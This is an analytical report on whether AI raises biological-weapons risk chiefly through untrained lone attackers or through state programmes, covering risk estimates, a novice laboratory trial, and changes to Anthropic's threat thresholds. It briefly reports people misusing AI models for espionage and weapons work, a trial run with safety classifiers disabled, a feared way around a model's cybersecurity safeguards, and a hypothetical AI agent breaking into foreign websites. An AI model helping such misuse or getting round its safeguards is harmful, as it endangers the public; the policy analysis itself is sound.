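Righetti defines a lone wolf as one person, or a group of up to five, who does not take direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Aum does not count as a lone wolf because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti gives Ivins as an example of a lone wolf, but the anthrax letters killed too few people to count as an epidemic.

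He thinks such an attacker faces three technical barriers: choosing a pathogen that would spread, acquiring the laboratory skill to make it, and planning well enough to get materials and escape notice. For each barrier, he proposes a test of whether AI has lowered it. The laboratory test would be met if, in a randomised trial, AI enabled ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a known virus within three months. The planning test would be met if judges appointed by the US national security community gave graduates' attack plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in a 2023 study. The pathogen test would be met if most members of a similar panel thought an expert team's design was likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

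To estimate the risk from these tests, Righetti multiplies six quantities. They are the number of people who could afford to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles, the chance that such a person tries in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He then asks how the risk would change if AI passes the tests for laboratory skill and planning. The table gives his rounded central values. Its last column is the product of the first four quantities, using his assumption that 67% of capable PhDs and 26% of other capable people would overcome the practical obstacles.

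| Group | People who could afford to try | Share able to do the laboratory work, now and with AI | Yearly number who would try, per million able people, now and with AI | Implied chance of an attack each year, now and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 0.6%, then 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.16%, then 3.4% |
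| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0.05%, then 1.0% |

Today the PhDs account for about three quarters of the danger from lone attackers, despite being fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. Righetti's own simulations give somewhat lower figures for the present, but the PhDs still come well ahead. Once AI passes his tests, their share falls to about a fifth, and people without PhDs account for nearly nine tenths of the increase in danger. Science graduates would still overtake the PhDs even if novices were no more willing to try than they are now, so the result doesn't depend on his assumption that easier work would tempt more people.

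Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimate, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement isn't independent. Everyone's ranges were also very wide, with Righetti's own range for the 1% figure running from 0.15% to 13%.

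These numbers show why a developer might reasonably put novices first, but they aren't evidence that AI is already helping novices, because the scenario assumes both the jump from 1% to 11% for science graduates and the smaller proportional gain for PhDs. Someone who believed the Danish assessment would assume a large gain for skilled people and almost none for everyone else, and would get the opposite ranking from the same arithmetic.

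A further scenario weakens the case for considering only novices. If AI also passed the test on choosing a pathogen, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to about 52,000. He adds this scenario to the first, so some of the increase depends on the larger number of capable novices. Still, professional scientists struggle with choosing a pathogen, and a state programme would want that ability at least as much as a lone graduate would.

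### Deterrence

Deterrence lowers the chance that a state uses its weapons, and that chance is what reverses the result in the invented example. A government has territory, a population and leaders who want to stay in power, so its enemies have something to threaten. It also has reason to hold back from using a contagious weapon, since the outbreak could spread back across its border. An individual who wants as many people as possible to die, and is ready to die too, is hard to deter.

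In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small number of people who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He argued that if a technology put mass destruction within easy reach of everyone, one of these people would almost certainly use it. Bostrom also thought that states remained a danger despite deterrence. He described a separate vulnerability in which powerful actors could cause devastation and would have an incentive to do so, for example if striking first looked safer than waiting.

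The historical record on whether states use such weapons is mixed. The Japanese army used biological weapons against Chinese civilians in the early 1940s. Righetti notes that Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. In both cases the victims had little means of retaliating in kind. A very low chance of use is a fair assumption for two nuclear powers facing each other, but a poor one for a government fighting rebels or a weak neighbour. A government that thought it could pass an outbreak off as natural would also have less reason to fear retaliation.

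Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, which happen without anyone deciding to attack, and the invented example leaves them out. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. If AI allowed a state programme to do more experiments, or more dangerous ones, it could add to the danger even if nobody intended to use a weapon.

Individuals can also be influenced. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person, perhaps partly because a contagious weapon would also kill their own side. Righetti thinks people who act alone may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies to protect.

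Difficulty also deters people, and AI could weaken that deterrent. From cases of terrorist planning and a survey of forecasters, Righetti estimates that among people who put a month's work into a biological weapon, about a third would still be trying after three months and only 8% after a year. The forecasters gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year, so most of the expected successes come from the few who don't give up. A model that shortened the work to a few months would bring in many people who now give up, so it would add more risk than one that helped only the most persistent. Righetti concludes that AI would have to help novices a great deal to raise the overall risk very much, which makes novices a less urgent problem than their numbers suggest.

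### Do skill and murderous intent ever coincide?

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known recent version of the argument about skill and intent. Fortune (2026) reported that it caused a great deal of discussion. Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability. Anyone able to release a plague is probably highly educated, with a career and a settled life to lose, while a disturbed loner may have the motive but can't do the work. Amodei fears that AI will guide the loner through it. He also discusses the danger from governments, but mainly because AI could help them impose totalitarian rule.

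The idea predates chatbots. In a 2008 chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba argued that biotechnology was becoming cheaper and more powerful so quickly that small groups would gain abilities once confined to governments. They doubted that the methods used to control nuclear weapons would work for biology, because those methods rely on states guarding scarce materials and biology has no comparable bottleneck.

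Amodei's version has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, expertise makes people less likely to want mass murder, perhaps because training selects for stability or because experts have more to lose. The forecasters Righetti surveyed disagreed, rating biology PhDs as orders of magnitude more likely than other people to attempt an epidemic weapon. Righetti adopted a milder estimate, with PhDs ten times as likely to try as science graduates. He reasons that specialists know the option exists and that people are more inclined to attempt something they expect to succeed at. Ivins is the obvious example, if the FBI was right about him.

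The weak reading needs only arithmetic. Suppose Righetti's present rates applied to everybody in each group, whether or not they could do the work. Then about 0.045 PhDs a year would try, or one every 22 years, along with 0.6 science graduates and two people from the rest of the population. Roughly 98% of would-be attackers would lack a relevant PhD, even though each PhD is far more likely to try. Skill and intent seldom meet because both are rare. If AI supplies the skill, the danger grows whatever experts are like as people. (The combined rate for novices also comes out fairly close to the one novice a year in the invented example, although Righetti's range for science graduates alone spans a factor of a hundred.)

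There may now be evidence that skilled people sometimes misuse AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that Anthropic has published a 154-page threat report with several cases of scientific researchers who used its models to develop biological weapons. If the newspaper has described the cases correctly, they count against the strong reading. They would count against it less if the researchers worked for a government, because they would then be evidence about states rather than about experts acting on their own. A developer also catches only the misuse it can recognise, and we can't judge from one company's cases how common the problem is.

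Sørensen raises a possibility that would weaken the argument. Scientists have careers, reputations and laboratories to lose, which has kept most of them from wrongdoing. If AI displaced large numbers of biologists, more people would have the training but less to lose. She thinks existing groups would be more likely to recruit these scientists than the scientists would be to become lone attackers, noting that Islamic State tried to recruit scientists and technicians from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. She labels this conjecture. The Danish centre estimates that at most 30,000 people in the world hold a virology doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses, so even a large rise in the share who are disaffected would involve relatively few people.

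### Does AI actually help novices in a laboratory?

The case for putting novices first depends on AI being able to give them skills they lack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public randomised trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

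AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group tended to get further through the steps before failing and did better at four of the five separate tasks, though only one difference came close to statistical significance. In a later analysis that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times.

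So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the top of the range for the main result, AI could have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, roughly the ten-point gain in Righetti's test. The trial's tasks were also easier than his, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials or join the steps into a single project. Righetti is one of the trial's co-authors, so the two studies are not independent.

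The estimate can replace the invented one in the earlier example. If AI multiplies the novice's 0.1% chance by 1.4, it adds 0.0004 successes a year instead of 0.004. The novice still comes out slightly ahead of five states that each have a 0.1% chance of using their weapons, but the states overtake the novice when that chance reaches 0.16% rather than 1.6%. This is a crude use of the result, because Hong and colleagues measured single laboratory tasks, not attacks, but it shows how much of the novice's lead came from assuming that AI would make success five times as likely.

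Participants' behaviour suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users did no better than light ones at the one task with enough successes to compare. Hong and colleagues think that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas novices often can't, which might be why models that beat specialists on written tests help so little in the lab. This explanation favours the Danish view over the premise that experts gain less, but the trial couldn't test it because every participant was a novice.

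Other evidence points to larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The institute also said novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were considerably more useful than PhD-level experts for diagnosing failed experiments. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It also describes rapid change from one generation of models to the next.

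Much of this evidence concerns written work, and someone can write an excellent plan without being able to carry it out. The same caution applies to RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argues, based on conversations with three 2024 models, that they could already guide motivated users. An earlier RAND exercise, which the Danish centre cites, found that teams planning a mock attack did no better with a language model than without one. According to TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, studies with human participants have produced inconsistent results on how much AI improves on an ordinary internet search.

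As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and the tools built on them have improved and people are getting better at using them. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, is now especially interested in "AI power users", who know how to get the most from a model but don't necessarily know any biology. They could be the novices that developers fear. For now, the claim that AI can give a beginner working laboratory skill is a forecast with some support, and a company that adopts safeguards because of it is taking a precaution.

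### Aum Shinrikyo

Richard Danzig, who had organised the Pentagon briefings on biological terrorism, later led a detailed reconstruction of Aum's failures with biological weapons. According to Sørensen, the cult attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. It had trouble both making and spreading its agents. Members also disrupted the work by repeatedly destroying equipment and material when they feared a police raid. Aum then turned to nerve gas.

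Sørensen takes this as evidence against the worry about untrained attackers. If a wealthy organisation with laboratories couldn't do it, a person with a chatbot is unlikely to. Islamic State had hundreds of people and more than ten million dollars a year for chemical and biological weapons. It used chemical weapons dozens of times but never fielded a biological one. She thinks these groups lacked practical skill and organisation, and that a model which answers questions well supplies neither.

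Defenders of the technical case can also cite Aum, which shows that people with the motive to kill thousands exist and that their lack of skill stopped them. A future model that could work out why an experiment failed, as an experienced colleague does, would remove that obstacle. The British findings on diagnosing failed experiments make such a model less far-fetched than it was when Danzig studied the cult.

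Even so, Aum would have had much more use for such a model than a graduate working alone. It had the space, equipment and years to act on good advice, and enough people to share the work. The cult's scientists also roughly fit the developers' written definition of a novice. Aum's case therefore supports safeguards against people with basic skills fairly well, but it gives little reason to assume that those people work alone. Groups like Aum are very rare, and lone graduates will always far outnumber them among possible attackers. But Aum, an organisation with its own laboratories, is the best historical example of the kind of attacker for whom a little more competence would make the most difference.

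## Does the framing spare companies and governments from naming states?

The American government publicly accuses other governments of working on biological weapons every year, in a report on how well countries keep their arms control agreements. This is evidence against the claim that companies and governments put amateurs first to avoid offending other states, since anyone with that motive should hesitate to make such accusations.

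In the April 2025 edition, apparently the latest, the State Department (2025) gave China, North Korea, Iran and Russia separate sections in the chapter on biological weapons. Its accusations against North Korea and Russia are stronger than those against the other two. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the department assessed that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. Recent editions have also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The department doubts that Iran has given up its interest in offensive work, and it says it can't tell whether China ever eliminated an old programme.

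The report discusses AI in connection with China. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department believed that the Chinese military continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses during 2024 and was using AI in that work. American officials had therefore publicly connected AI with a rival's military biology by April 2025, though they had not gone as far as accusing China of using AI to build a biological weapon. OpenAI published a threshold that month that describes the harm as terrorism by non-state actors, when a developer that wanted to include states could have cited an official source.

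The accused governments deny the charges, and Russia has made accusations of its own. In 2022 it claimed that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it became the first country to take such a complaint to the UN Security Council under the Convention. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. A company that named Russia in its biological threat model would be entering that dispute. But it could write "state programme" without naming a country, and Anthropic used almost those words for eleven months.

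### How "state programs" left Anthropic's thresholds

When Anthropic announced its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, its example of catastrophic misuse was the creation of biological weapons by "terrorists or state actors". In its log of later changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it added a threshold for state programmes on March 31, 2025. Under the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), a model would cross the threshold if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" to develop weapons, for example by designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing work, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic expected to require a stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-4, for such a model, but it hadn't yet written the requirements.

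The state threshold lasted until February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the row on novel weapons concerns "threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example. The new wording dropped "state" but kept "moderately resourced", which suggests that Anthropic edited the old sentence rather than writing a new one. Anthropic changed the row again in version 3.3, on May 26. The changes it lists for version 3.4, from July, don't include that row, so the "well-resourced team" in the current policy dates from May.

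| Date | Document | Attacker in the higher biological threshold | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Announcement of the first policy | "terrorists or state actors" (an example of misuse, not a threshold) | Not specified |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1, unchanged in 2.2 | "moderately resourced state programs" | Substantial help, such as novel designs, faster existing work or much lower barriers |
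| February 2026 | Version 3.0 | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Version 3.3, unchanged in 3.4 | "a well-resourced team" | Replacing a scarce world-leading specialist, for weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19 |

Anthropic said it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason can't explain why state programmes disappeared, because they were already gone in February. In the log, Anthropic describes the February version only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement.

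In that announcement, Anthropic said it had always expected some safeguards at the higher levels, such as making models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors, to be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by the time models became that capable, governments would see the danger and help. Instead, it wrote, governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. Its own test results were also ambiguous, since models passed most of the quick biological tests but this didn't prove that the danger was high. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

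Anthropic's published explanation for the rewrite is that it couldn't keep the old promises by itself. The announcement doesn't argue that state programmes had become less dangerous, and it uses hostile governments as its example of the problem, which a company trying to avoid the subject would be unlikely to do. The explanation fits the charge that companies favour attackers they can stop much better than the charge that they avoid naming states for diplomatic reasons.

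On the least generous reading, Anthropic saw that it would soon have to protect the public against state programmes, knew it couldn't, and rewrote the threshold before anyone could hold it to the promise. None of the critics discussed so far has made that accusation, but the text is consistent with it. Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is to apply protections "at least as strong" as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detection and response. A higher standard, meant to stop even well-staffed attackers, appears only among the recommendations to industry. Anthropic partly answers this objection in the announcement, where it says it could have defined the stricter tiers so that compliance was easy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

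The framing may also have an innocent explanation. A modest government laboratory and a rich private group may want the same help from a model, so it makes sense to describe them by money and skill rather than by who funds them. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it is focused on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", and a government team could be one of those. The row about automated research, which covers research on weapons, still mentions users backed by "top-tier states". Anyone removing awkward references to governments would have noticed it. The old phrase also didn't name a country, so it can't have caused much offence.

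The change in what counts as help matters more than the missing word. Suppose a model let a government with forty trained scientists produce a known agent in one year instead of three. Under the 2025 wording, the model would have crossed the higher threshold by substantially accelerating existing work, and Anthropic would have needed stricter safeguards. Under the present wording it would not cross that threshold, because the agent isn't novel and the model hasn't replaced a specialist the government would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic would still apply the safeguards it designed for attackers with basic training, which have been in place for its relevant models since May 2025.

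In another respect, the May revision broadened the threshold, which had covered weapons with consequences "far beyond" those of COVID-19 in February and now includes weapons that would be only as bad. But this doesn't restore the protection against a state using a chatbot to speed up an ordinary programme, which is the help a state with competent scientists is most likely to want.

### Companies that accuse governments

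Anthropic is generally willing to single out China. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide. Anthropic said that the hackers had broken into a few of them and that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Two months earlier it had stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever that company operated. Amodei later estimated that this cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

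Amodei has also campaigned for tighter export controls on AI chips. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, which makes the chips and wanted to sell them to China, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Accusing Beijing of hacking put no sales in China at risk, because Anthropic didn't offer Claude there. The sales ban and the quarrel with Nvidia did put money at risk, which makes it hard to believe that fear of upsetting China decides what Anthropic writes. The company might still be more cautious about accusing states over biology. When hackers use Claude, Anthropic has records of what they typed and can compare them with known groups. It would need much more evidence to accuse a foreign ministry of planning an epidemic, and a false accusation of that kind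 would do more harm.

One of Anthropic's statements does mention China, states and biological weapons together. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its models' abilities by collecting millions of the models' answers. It argued that American developers build safeguards to stop state and non-state actors from developing biological weapons, and that models copied this way would probably lack them. That same week, it published version 3.0, whose biological rows do not include state programmes.

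This is the closest thing in Anthropic's record to a description of the attacker that changes with the writer's purpose. Anthropic named states as a biological weapons threat when it was arguing against Chinese competitors and for chip controls, but not when it was setting out its own duties. The two texts differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other, since "threat actors" can include a government. A single pair of documents can't show whether anybody intended the difference. *The Adolescence of Technology* follows a similar pattern. Amodei discusses biological weapons mainly as something that individuals and small groups might use, and he names the Chinese Communist Party when discussing who might use AI to seize power.

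Meta offers a better test of the charge that companies avoid naming states for fear of offending Beijing, because it has far more to lose in China than OpenAI does. Its social networks are blocked there, but it earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China. If that fear shaped these policies, Meta's should be the more tactful. But Meta's framework is the one that mentions "state actors", while OpenAI's threshold for novices is worded around terrorists. The comparison is evidence against the charge, though it covers only two companies and Meta's phrase applies to its threat scenarios in general.

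A product policy might neglect the governments on the State Department's list for a more ordinary reason. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially serve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A weapons scientist in Pyongyang would need a false account, a stolen model or a competitor's model, whereas a science graduate in Ohio needs only a subscription. A company thinking about its customers will think first of people like the graduate.

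### What Washington says about rivals and biology

American officials are as blunt about biotechnology as they are about hacking. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in "countries of concern" and gave China as an example. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, especially Chinese ones linked to the military. An earlier bill named five companies, but the final act relies on official lists instead, either out of tact or because that was better drafting.

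The charge that the framing avoids naming states for diplomatic reasons has better support in documents that cover AI and biology together. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, warns in its biosecurity passage that "malicious actors" could use AI to help them make harmful pathogens. The plan names China a few pages earlier, over standards and diplomacy, where it calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but it does not name China over this danger. The proposed measures may explain the difference. They mostly concern how companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, and such checks might catch an amateur but would do little against a government with its own equipment.

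Two months later, on September 23, 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "many countries" were continuing extremely risky research into biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The Convention has never had a verification system, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001, so his promise was a notable change of tone.

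Trump's proposal weakens the claim that politicians talk about terrorists to avoid talking about states, because it was about whether states keep their word. He presented AI as a remedy for the danger from laboratories. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and accused many countries of dangerous research, but he didn't name any of them. He also didn't explain how the system would work. Software can search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for signs of a weapons programme, but it can't see inside a closed building unless the government lets in inspectors or sensors, and earlier talks failed over that access.

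### Whom did the Claude Fable 5 restriction target?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to an AI model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it was not simply a case of Washington treating foreign states as the threat. It was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

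The directive didn't single out China or any other country. It would have treated a Canadian engineer in San Francisco the same as a customer in Shanghai, though Anthropic was unwilling to serve customers there. Rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, on June 12.

Biology wasn't the reason either. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. (Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic had released it to far fewer users.) Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it hadn't received a detailed written justification. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the government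 lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a Commerce Department review.

The episode is therefore weak evidence about biological threat models, but it does show that American officials were willing to inconvenience friendly countries, including Britain, for eighteen days.

### Friendly governments

So far the states in question have been America's rivals, which American companies can criticise at fairly little risk. Allies and partners, however, buy AI services, host data centres and invest in the companies. The charge of diplomatic convenience is more plausible for these states, because a developer has an obvious reason not to describe a customer as a potential maker of biological weapons.

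AI companies have large commercial ties to Gulf states. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI is helping to build a large computing centre in the United Arab Emirates with G42, a local company. In July 2025, when Anthropic was considering Gulf investment, Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told employees that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He wasn't pleased about that, but he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

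No public evidence suggests that Qatar or the Emirates has a biological weapons programme, and neither has a section in the State Department's biological chapter. A threat model that leaves them out may be convenient and also correct. But the chapter is an imperfect guide to friendly countries, because it reflects treaty membership and American intelligence priorities as well as danger. It covers whether governments keep their commitments, so one that never joined the Convention would not naturally appear there. Israel, which has never joined, and Egypt, which signed in 1972 but hasn't ratified, are both close American partners. Their absence from the Convention doesn't show that they have weapons.

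Friendly countries can also become hostile. In the 1980s the United States saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, and the Commerce Department licensed an American culture collection to send anthrax samples to Iraqi universities. A Senate investigation later documented the shipments. By 1990, when Joshua Lederberg raised the danger with the White House, Iraq had an offensive biological weapons programme. A rule allowing shipments to recognised institutions in friendly countries would have let those orders through, and a similar rule for vetted access to AI models would carry the same risk.

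None of the biological thresholds described so far mentions or exempts allies. Meta's "state actors" and the "state programs" that Anthropic wrote about in 2025 would both include friendly governments. OpenAI's threshold for expert help with novel threats covers anyone with the necessary skill. As written, then, the thresholds treat allies as potential attackers just as much as rivals. It is less clear whether anyone tests for threats from allies, because a company can't investigate an ally's military laboratories and its own government is unlikely to encourage it to try.

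Anthropic has come nearest to a principle for deciding which governments count. In its recommendations to the industry on novel weapons, the security a developer needs depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime". In the row on automated research, Anthropic states more explicitly that those who accept an industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their model weights. Any government that joined, whether ally or rival, would drop off the list of threats. This is fairer than sorting countries by friendship, but it leaves open who decides that a regime is credible. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have shown that a government can sign a strict agreement and break it for decades.

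### Terrorists as a shared enemy in the US–China talks

The United States and China have the most to gain from talking about terrorists instead of each other. The Security Council also focused on non-state actors in Resolution 1540, and both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit. If the lone-actor framing is diplomatically useful anywhere, it should be in AI talks between the two countries.

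Official talks between the United States and China have mostly been about other things. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first round, held in Switzerland in 2024, based partly on the accounts of four people who attended. The American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese side treated that as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

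The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China on AI until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. They feared it mostly as a cyberweapon. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

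When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries of the agreement, and neither mentions biological weapons, terrorists or any other attacker.

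Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with systems that go wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious reason to call would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. Either terrorists or one of the two governments could carry out a deliberate attack, and the channel might be most useful for assuring the other side that an attack came from someone else.

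The shared enemy is much easier to find in unofficial proposals. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged the two leaders to look for common ground on keeping AI from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. They mention a Brookings report from this year on a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors. Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit such talks with preparing the way for the official meeting in 2024. People who want the two governments to cooperate do seem to find terrorism a convenient topic to start with.

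China's government also warns about non-state actors, so the framing isn't an American invention to avoid offending China. The first version of China's national framework on AI safety, from 2024, mentioned lower barriers for "non-experts". The second, from September 2025, warned that extremist groups and terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge of biological and other weapons. The American and Chinese governments both have domestic reasons to worry about such people, regardless of their relations with each other.

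Focusing on terrorists doesn't remove all the friction between the two countries either. MacCarthy and Schonander also argue that China's open models, whose weights anyone can download, are riskier than American ones. They cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. An American negotiator who raised the danger of terrorists would soon be complaining about a Chinese company. Beijing could answer, much as its delegation did in 2024, that the complaint was another attempt to restrict Chinese technology.

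The next exchange is due in November 2026. If the agenda includes biological terrorism but not state programmes, that will be the best evidence yet that these two governments find terrorists the easiest attackers to discuss. It would still be weak evidence about company policies, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their thresholds for novices well before the talks revived.

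## Does the framing suit developers' work for governments and armed forces?

A company that sells AI to a government has to trust that government to some extent. The commercial criticism of the lone-actor framing is that it makes this trust too easy.

The charge starts with a developer deciding that the likely attacker is a private person with little training. It builds safeguards that restrict unknown users and relax for people whose identity and purpose it can check, and a government department passes such checks more easily than almost anyone. The department can then buy the model, test it using secret knowledge the company lacks, and advise the company on which threats are serious. After a few years the company relies on the department for money, expertise and warnings, and nothing in its threat model prompts it to ask what the department might do with the AI.

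That question is awkward in biology even when a government has given up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids work according to its purpose, so much the same experiment can be lawful for defence and unlawful for attack. In September 2001 Americans learned that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said both projects were defensive, but some arms control specialists thought the bomblets breached the treaty. Safeguards aimed at a lone graduate would not have hindered the scientists on either project.

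### Which came first?

Developers described the untrained attacker before they had much military business. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its judgement about "non-state actors" in March 2023. Anthropic reported in July 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity specialists. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped the ban but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons.

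| Date | Threat models and safety testing | Government business |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Outside experts test GPT-4, and OpenAI publishes its judgement about non-state actors | OpenAI's policy bans military uses |
| July to November 2023 | Anthropic reports its biological testing, and its first policy mentions "terrorists or state actors"; Britain sets up its AI Safety Institute | No change to OpenAI's ban |
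| January 2024 | No change | OpenAI drops the ban |
| April to August 2024 | The US nuclear security agency starts testing Claude; OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a study of AI in biology laboratories; OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic announces exceptions for government users |
| November 2024 | No change | Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies |
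| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state programmes | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security work |
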